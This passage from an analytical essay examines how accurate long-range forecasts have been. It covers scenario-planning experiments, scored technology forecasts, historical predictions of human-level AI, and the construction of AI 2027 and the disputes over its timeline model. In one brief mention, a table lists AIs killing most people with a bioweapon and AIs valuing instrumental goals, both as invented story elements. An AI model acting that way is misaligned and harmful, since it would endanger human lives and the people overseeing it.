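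It is less certain that the exercises also made forecasts less accurate. Caplan writes that experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely worsened the experts' scores. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise would have improved their scores. The 158% figure is an error regardless of what happened to Canada, so it is the firmer result.

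Tetlock did find one use for such exercises, which was to partly correct experts' tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Exercises that took the experts back to the conditions of the time moved their recollections closer to what they had actually predicted. People reviewing their own AI scenarios could benefit from this, although a written scenario already preserves most of what its author predicted. When the experts instead imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

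### Ranges instead of probabilities

The same inflation can be useful if the forecaster has to give a range. Schoemaker (1993), an early advocate of scenario planning, ran two experiments on how scenarios affect people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs stayed consistent. He concluded that scenarios seem to help psychologically by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction error, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

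Suppose a planner is 80% confident that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2036. She then reads one detailed story in which it arrives in 2027 and another in which progress stalls until 2050. Both stories will probably seem more likely to her than they should, so she widens her range to between 2027 and 2050. If her first range was far too narrow, as such ranges often are, this error has made her better calibrated. But if she had started with a range from 2027 to 2060, she might not have been overconfident, and widening it further would only make her forecast less informative.

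The evidence for this benefit is thin. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all of which used students. Two of them, Schoemaker's and one by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), measured the effect on confidence and reached conflicting conclusions. By 2015, scenario planning had been common for decades. In 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. Companies evidently adopted it without evidence from controlled studies that it improved managers' judgement.

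Part of the disagreement could come from different definitions of "confidence". A person can widen a range and also feel surer that the answer lies inside it. Experimenters would then see confidence fall if they measured the range's width, but rise if they asked people how sure they felt.

### One story or several, written or read

A set of several scenarios should do less harm than one if the scenarios differ on the question being judged. Both endings of AI 2027 follow the same story of rapid progress, in which AI automates its own development, so a reader who finishes both has not imagined a slower course. The Centre for Future Generations' set is better in this respect because it includes a plateau.

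Tetlock's results suggest that a reader who works through all five of those scenarios will overestimate how likely each one is. The reader can check for this by adding up the probabilities they assign, which should total less than 100% because the five scenarios do not cover every possible future. A reader of a single scenario cannot make this check, and Koehler's review suggests that they will become more confident in that one future only.

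It is less clear whether writing a scenario or reading one raises people's probabilities more. The forecasters in Istanbul only read a clause about Poland, while Carroll's students pictured a victory themselves, and both gave higher probabilities as a result. Neither experiment compared people who wrote a story with people who read it. That comparison would fairly test Kokotajlo's view that writing a future out in full exposes the holes in its plot.

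Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating that probability. They suggested that forecasters like detail because it is informative. A prediction that inflation will be between 6% and 9% tells the listener more than a prediction of between 3% and 12%, but is less likely to be right. Scenario writers can reasonably make the same trade if readers understand that detail makes a story less likely as well as more informative.

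None of these experiments used a story about AI, or one nearly as long as AI 2027. Length might even make a scenario less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the parts of a description clashed. For instance, people correctly thought it less likely that a man was both bored by music and played jazz for a hobby than that either was true of him. A long scenario gives readers many chances to meet a step that seems absurd, and some may finish more sceptical than they started.

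Unlike the Istanbul forecasters, readers of AI 2027 also learn that several well-informed people consider the future described plausible, which alone gives them some reason to raise their estimates. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of the story itself by giving one group the full scenario and another only its dates and a description of its authors, then asking both groups for the probability of AGI by 2030.

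## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

The laboratory experiments show how a story can sway people's estimates, but not whether published technology forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Several researchers have compared old forecasts with what happened. Their reported success rates range from 14% to 76%, partly because they defined success differently.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

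In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how many had arrived.

Eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast independently, as Muehlhauser explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 a plain error, and 5 a baffling one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of pervasive computer use in business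 and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

The averaging rule was fairly strict. A forecast that six experts scored 2 and the other two scored 3 failed with an average of 2.25, although most of the panel thought it had come true. The experts also differed greatly over how many of the hundred forecasts had come true, and disagreed most about loosely worded ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

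Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that the innovations on their main list were very likely by 2000. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser converts those odds into probabilities between 17% and 83%, and infers that they gave each item on the main list a probability above 83%. If so, they were hugely overconfident. They also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in the book, but Muehlhauser thinks most readers would take its hundreds of statements as predictions.

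An innovation forecast to arrive by 2000 can miss only by coming later or never, so all the errors on such a list are in the same direction. From the 45%, we can therefore work out how often Kahn and Wiener's dates were too early, but not how often they were too late.

### What researchers counted as a success

Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a technology forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, whether early or late. The allowed error was 30% of the lead time, which is the number of years between the forecast and the date it gives. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of the study's forecasts with lead times of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with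 longer lead times did, even though they were allowed larger errors.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000*. Her team could establish the outcomes of 435 of them, and 35% of those had succeeded. This time accuracy did not fall with lead time. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three, so one would expect similar success rates if errors grow in proportion to lead time.

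Mullins also covered population, energy and the economy, but this does not explain why her success rate was so much higher than the other team's 14%, since 37% of the long-range technology forecasts she assessed also succeeded. The two teams shared a member and applied the same rule, and their results apparently differed because they started from different documents.

Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76 out of 1, for 81 statements about military technology in 2020. The statements came from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army each rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had a system that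 had passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967, for 2000 | Average expert rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the lead time | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, at least 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the lead time | 35% |
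| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, from the 1990s, for 2020 | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The scoring rules alone could produce much of this difference. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain robot in 2020, and a company began selling it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the robot was available by 2020, but Fye and Mullins would mark it as a failure because their rule required the robot to appear no earlier than late 2012.

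Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a research area that had advanced and still attracted investment, whether or not anyone had built the system. A forecast of commercial fusion power by 2020 would probably pass that test. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so both had a professional interest in showing that long-range forecasts are a sound guide to research spending. But they made their procedure stricter in one respect by deleting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned cautious statements into flat predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

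### Which forecasts did better

Forecasts about information technology did best in two of these studies. Albright's experts judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's data, 36 of 38 statements about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 about weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggested that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend that continued.

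This is encouraging for AI forecasts only to the extent that AGI also depends on such trends. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress through "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People can forecast grind fairly well, but insights are harder to forecast, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many of the AI predictions they collected assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, without showing that no new insight was needed. Aschenbrenner's argument from growing computing power and better algorithms is more detailed, but it relies on the same assumption if better algorithms depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

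Accuracy also seems to depend on the forecasting method. In Mullins's data, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and games, and 16% for expert opinion. Fye and colleagues had also found quantitative methods the most accurate overall, but in their data experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

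The low figure for experts is weak evidence, because all but one of those 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. One of its predictions was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. More than half of the scenario forecasts also came from one report, published in 1979, which had a success rate of 25%. Success rates varied widely even among reports that used the same method. Among those that extended quantitative trends, a NASA report on space had a success rate of 68% and a United Nations report on agriculture had one of 20%. Mullins tried and failed to build a statistical model that would predict a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, lead time and origin.

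### Early, late and missing forecasts

Mullins found, as Fye and colleagues had before, that long-range forecasts were as likely to date an event too early as too late. This counts against the view that technology forecasters are generally too optimistic. However, researchers can measure a forecast's timing error only after the event has happened, so the average would leave out a prediction of a Moon colony for 2000, even though that date is already decades too early. Forecasts therefore probably lean more towards dates that are too early than these figures suggest.

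None of these studies counted technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their own work, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it failed to foresee. Apreda and colleagues found both missed developments and false alarms in their medical-device exercise, and they attribute both to experts' inability to reason consistently about functions, or what a device has to do, rather than what it currently looks like. For example, an expert who pictures a better needle for testing blood sugar may overlook a sensor that needs no blood. This explanation is plausible, but Apreda and colleagues inferred it from the same errors it is supposed to explain, and they checked the forecasts after only five years. A fairer test would train one panel to think in functions and compare its forecasts with those of an untrained panel.

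### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert.

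This clustering is a bad sign for the forecasts' accuracy if it persists over time. People who said "in twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 were predicting AI for 1990, 2010 and 2030, and at most one of them can be right. One proposed explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a researcher's work seem important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern of lead times, which they took as a hint that recent predictions suffer from the same biases. This is weak evidence, because a forecast of AI in twenty years looks the same whether AI is twenty years away or sixty. Predictions made in 2010 with lead times of 16 to 25 years point to dates between 2026 and 2035, so most have not yet proved right or wrong.

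The collection also over-represents people who wanted to announce a date. Someone who expects AI in 2150 has little reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, removed duplicates and doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares these public statements with surveys of roughly similar people and finds that the surveys gave dates about a decade later, although only about half of the surveys differed clearly from the statements. A reader who sees only the published predictions will therefore think that researchers expect AI sooner than they do.

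The oldest predictions look too optimistic. All six from before 1980 had lead times below the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Among later predictions, lead times changed little over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its lead time was only 0.13.

### Experts and non-experts

The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts did no better than non-experts. They based this on their finding that 13 of 33 non-expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, a similar share to the experts'.

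This conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala apparently used recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

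Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers, and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group put AI more than 75 years away. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups contained only 13 and 16 people.

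The gap of about 18 years between the groups could easily arise because people choose their field based on their beliefs, since someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it. But people who work on AGI may also know more about it, so the data don't show which group is biased. The gap does undermine any claim that experts and laypeople make the same guesses.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

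Critics sometimes say that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, then an editor at Wired, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that the computer scientist Pattie Maes had plotted public predictions of when people could upload their minds to computers. The dates reportedly matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

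Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts checked instead whether older people predicted shorter waits for AI. If the idea were right, a 30-year-old would predict AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, which would produce a strong negative correlation between age and predicted wait. The correlation was −0.017, or practically zero. The misread column does not affect either test, because neither depends on who was an expert.

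This is evidence against only one form of desirability bias. The law might still hold for mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would. People might also want AI for other reasons, such as money or prestige, which would not tie their predictions to their age.

### How much these records say about distant dates

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for scored forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. One reason is vague wording. In 1964, forecasters predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts of the period were precise enough to check, such as a 1972 prediction that the air would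 contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000.

It is hard to judge forecasters' calibration if they gave no probabilities, even when it is clear which of their forecasts came true. Muehlhauser found that most of the old forecasters either gave no indication of their confidence or used words such as "likely", which people interpret very differently.

A success rate also depends on how hard the questions were. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 predictions about mental health care, made in 1981 for 2011. Nine predicted that something would happen and nine that it would not, and 13 of the 18 were right. Coin flips would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably beat chance. But someone who expected mental health care to stay the same might also have beaten chance, and nobody recorded such a forecast for comparison. For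 the same reason, Muehlhauser is not convinced by the comparisons with random guessing in Fye's and Mullins's studies.

Tetlock's work on political experts avoids most of these problems because he asked for probabilities on precisely worded questions. He has said that nobody can predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", but when he published his results in 2005, most of the forecasts he called long-term looked only three to five years ahead, and few of his ten-year questions had resolved. Muehlhauser adds that accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years, though less than he had assumed.

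People also remember some old forecasts because they came true. In 2014 journalists praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no quantitative check. To reduce this selection bias, *The track record of futurists seems fine* commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who had thought seriously about technology but were famous for their fiction rather than for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Some selection bias may remain, because a reputation for foresight may have helped to sell their novels.

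Kott and Perconti draw a more hopeful conclusion than Muehlhauser. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they argue that long-term forecasts can be accurate enough to inform NATO's decisions about research. Armies need such forecasts because a major weapons programme often takes two decades to produce a working system, and the science behind it may take another ten years. A research manager choosing between lasers and better sensors benefits from knowing which is likely to work by 2020, even if it arrives a few years early. However, Kott and Perconti did not score dates, which a government needs when deciding how soon to prepare for AGI.

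Better records will take time to build. Muehlhauser wrote in 2019 that Open Philanthropy would keep attaching probabilities to its long-range forecasts, though no one could score the first ten-year forecasts until the late 2020s.

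## How AI 2027 was built and the dispute over its timeline model

AI 2027 came with much of its reasoning and the code for its timeline model, so outsiders could look for mistakes without waiting for AGI. Its authors and critics have since found several, and the largest made the model's dates too early.

### How the team wrote the story

Eli Lifland described how AI 2027 was written in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, who worked part-time, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the story through to its end once, then discarded it and started again.

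Kokotajlo and colleagues based AI 2027 on trends, wargames, outside feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how a situation might develop, and got feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in AI technical work. On another page, the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, puts the number of reviewers in the hundreds. These counts don't show what the reviewers objected to or what changed in response. Readers can check the trends and compare Kokotajlo's 2021 story with what happened, but outsiders can't check what he learned at OpenAI.

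Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, security, the goals of AIs, and "takeoff", which here means the path from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly every mental task). Alexander argued in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. This is truer of some supplements than of others. The team took the story's computing figures from early work on the compute supplement, and chose the AIs' goals from a list of hypotheses that became the goals supplement. But the timelines and takeoff supplements came later, when changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work. Lifland said that the takeoff forecast affected the spacing of some milestones, but that otherwise these two supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning.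 The story's best-known date therefore did not come from the timelines model published to support it.

The story and its supplements also mix claims that rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of claim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Measured | In early 2025, a leading model could do coding tasks that take people about 15 minutes, with 80% success. |
| Extrapolated | OpenBrain trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. |
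| Judged | AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. Superintelligence follows automated coding within about a year. |
| Invented for the story | Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee votes on whether to slow down. AIs kill most people with a bioweapon. |

The dates depend most on the claims based on judgment. If superintelligence takes ten years to follow automated coding, the scenario will be badly wrong even if all the measured and extrapolated claims are right.

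### Detail against likelihood

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but it would have given other people less to dispute or build on. For example, the AIs in the story value things that are useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%, but any other specific goal would have been unlikely too.

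He also saw a problem with always choosing the most likely next event. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more such events, but each one would have given critics an implausible detail to attack. If most drastic events would delay AI, as the essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued, then leaving them out for fear of ridicule biases a scenario toward early dates.

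While working on the second ending, the authors tried for a while to write a good outcome in which developers had much more than a few months to make their AIs safe, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Kokotajlo says that writing a future out in full exposes plot holes of this kind. The authors' failure to find such assumptions is weaker evidence about the world, since a few writers may have missed a realistic route to that outcome.

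### The year in the title

When the project began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. According to Lifland, this was mostly a matter of judgement. Models already seemed good at most things except long tasks, and developers had not yet done much training on those. Kokotajlo also thought that by about 2027 AI would reach the top score on every benchmark he could extrapolate.

By the launch, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team put the chance of slower progress at about 80%.

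Other forecasters on the project expected later dates. The timelines supplement forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the supplement, reports median forecasts of 2028 from the supplement's co-author Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland and 2033 from FutureSearch. All three gave 2027 as one of the most likely years.

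AI 2027 disclosed this at launch in a front-page footnote, which said that the scenario showed something like the team's mode and that their medians were later. But far more people read a title than a footnote, and the team didn't put the explanation in the main text until November 2025. The date also stayed the same while the reason for it changed from one author's median to a mode that the team roughly shared. That looks like anchoring, although 2027 may really have been the modal year.

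The supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), also made its forecasts conditional on no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. Any of these events would delay AI, so anyone who reads the forecasts as unconditional will expect AI too early.

### How the original model worked

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The first, time-horizon extension, starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR had found that time horizons were doubling at a fairly steady rate, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls such a line "a great place for a forecast to start".

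The calculation started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a first doubling that took about 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose ten years. They also had to decide whether later doublings would take as long as the first. Lifland gave 45% weight to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings slowing down.

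If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months. The table applies this formula and the constant rate to three thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. The last threshold is hypothetical.

| Time horizon required | Doublings needed | Months at a constant rate | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
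| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 | 41 |

The model then adds a few months for making the coder fast and cheap, and shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research. Research starts at 1.1 times its unaided speed, and this multiplier rises day by day until it reaches 8.5, in Lifland's central estimate, when the superhuman coder arrives. The model repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which produces a spread of dates.

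The forecasters preferred the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold, about a month of well-specified coding work, and adds time for several further gaps, such as the greater complexity of real software projects. The forecasters estimated the gaps by judgement. With Lifland's numbers, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028. His own median was later, 2030, because he thought the factors missing from the models would mostly cause delay.

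### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model after working through its code. titotal mainly criticized the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, any number of doublings fits within 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. This is why, in the table, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to ten years adds 28 months at a constant rate but only 8 months on the accelerating curve.

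When a Reddit user lowered the simulation's starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Lifland and his colleagues replied that this test should not change the time horizon without also changing the doubling time. In their view, doublings get faster because models have reached a certain level of ability, so a model with a much shorter time horizon would also have a much longer doubling time. This answers the objection about nanosecond time horizons but not the one about the threshold, on which Lifland and Jurkovic differed by a factor of 80 and the accelerating curve made their disagreement almost irrelevant.

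The 10% figure did matter. At 5% the limit would be 90 months instead of 45, and at 15% it would be 30. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every accelerating run, with no allowance for uncertainty and little explanation. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data allow many different curves.

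titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The median accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. The multiplier for AI's help with research fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made progress on algorithms 3 to 30% faster.

This turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up, which is the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code therefore used a multiplier of about 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, instead of the intended 1.87 or so, which is one plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit the past much better, but the forecasters admitted that this was largely luck, since they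 had not run that test before publishing.

The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation instead used date ranges that each forecaster entered by hand. The curve gave an 80% confidence interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching the best human score, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The AI 2027 team said that the curve had informed these ranges and that they had good reasons to adjust it, but accepted that their explanation was unclear. titotal at first accused them of leaving this input out of the write-up, but withdrew the accusation after finding it in a table.

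A graph the authors had shared widely did not come from the model either. They had drawn a simplified curve on which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier. They apologised, but pointed out that the model's own central path showed shorter time horizons in 2025 than the graph. New AI models that roughly matched the graph would have seemed to support the forecast even more strongly if the authors had plotted the model's real output.

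### What the authors conceded and replaced

The authors paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, under a bounty scheme for finding mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but later added that it plausibly would. After they fixed every problem the two critics had raised and made a few small improvements of their own, the first method's median with Lifland's numbers moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

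The AI 2027 team did not concede titotal's broader point, that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support from theory or data. Lifland answered that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they never give a date, and he thought a rough model was better than intuition alone. This is a good argument for making a forecast, but people who rely on one need to know how much the answer changes when one doubtful number changes, and that was hard to find out from the original write-up.

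In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model drops the RE-Bench step and has three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI improves its "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. The third covers how fast AI then improves itself.

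The new model still extends METR's trend, but as a function of "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is training computation, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The time horizon now grows more slowly if investment slows. The model also accounts for research getting harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and for the computing power that experiments need. The factor by which doublings get easier is now an uncertain parameter, with a median of 8% per doubling.

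With Lifland's central numbers and an accelerating curve, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before that point. It attributes about one year each to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, the computing needs of experiments, and new values for other inputs, mainly those that govern the time horizon. Most of the shift came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

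titotal's main objection still applies to the new model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. It reports that changing only the factor for how much easier each doubling of time horizon gets could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It also suggests that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine that factor.

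### Which faults are biases

The errors found in AI 2027's timeline model suggest a bias toward early dates but don't prove one. The model had a bug in its multiplier, assumed that research would not get harder, and left out the computing needs of experiments. All three made the dates too early, and the forecasters accept that the first two were mistakes. If errors were equally likely to make dates too early or too late, three independent corrections would all point to later dates only one time in eight. But these three were not independent, and critics who doubt an early date search hardest for errors that produced it.

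Earlier models by other people have erred by predicting AGI too late. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which influenced AI 2027, originally predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating it for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Lifland has partly guarded against a bias toward early dates by adding time for mistakes he has not found yet. He now thinks his own median of 2030 was closer to the truth than the December 2028 median from the model he preferred. He similarly moved the new model's median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032.

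Informed people can still reasonably disagree about the shape of the curve. The authors argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon will become infinite, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. Lifland now gives 90% weight to accelerating curves, twice as much as before titotal's critique. The argument is plausible for the long run, but it doesn't show when the acceleration becomes noticeable. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 and not in 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. Switching to a constant doubling time while keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers delays the forecast arrival of fully automated coding by five years, to 2034.

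With a choice this open, a forecaster's existing beliefs can influence the answer. Lifland tried to prevent that by first estimating how much harder it is to get from one time horizon to another, and only then looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. This order makes it harder to choose an estimate because of the date it produces, though he already had a view about when AGI would arrive.

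AI models now succeed far more often on short tasks than on long ones. His theory also implies that this gap should narrow if models are acquiring the general skills that long tasks need, and METR could observe that before any time horizon becomes infinite. Lifland said in the interview that the gap was perhaps not narrowing yet.

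## AI scenarios checked against later events

The dispute over AI 2027's timeline model was about events that had not happened yet. By late 2026, readers could also check what Kokotajlo and his co-authors had written about the years since 2022 against what happened. Many of the people who have graded these predictions wrote them or closely follow the work of those who did.

### The 2021 story

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* divides Kokotajlo's story into 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. According to its yearly counts, 19 were totally correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. The most impressive predictions were about computing and money. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo expected the largest training run of 2024 to take about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and he expected AI revenue to pay back training costs within about a year.

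Kokotajlo's forecasts about markets and society were less accurate. He expected excitement about chatbots to fade in 2024, and the chip shortage to ease because the industry had built many new factories. Only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. The blog Second Thoughts counted his failed forecast about AI propaganda against AI 2027, but Kokotajlo pointed out that it came from his earlier story.

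The grader thought Kokotajlo had underestimated how capable AI would become. These verdicts are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and had to decide whether lines such as "The hype is building" were predictions. Kokotajlo scored far better than Isaac Asimov, whom Arb Research had graded on the same scale, but Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

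### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

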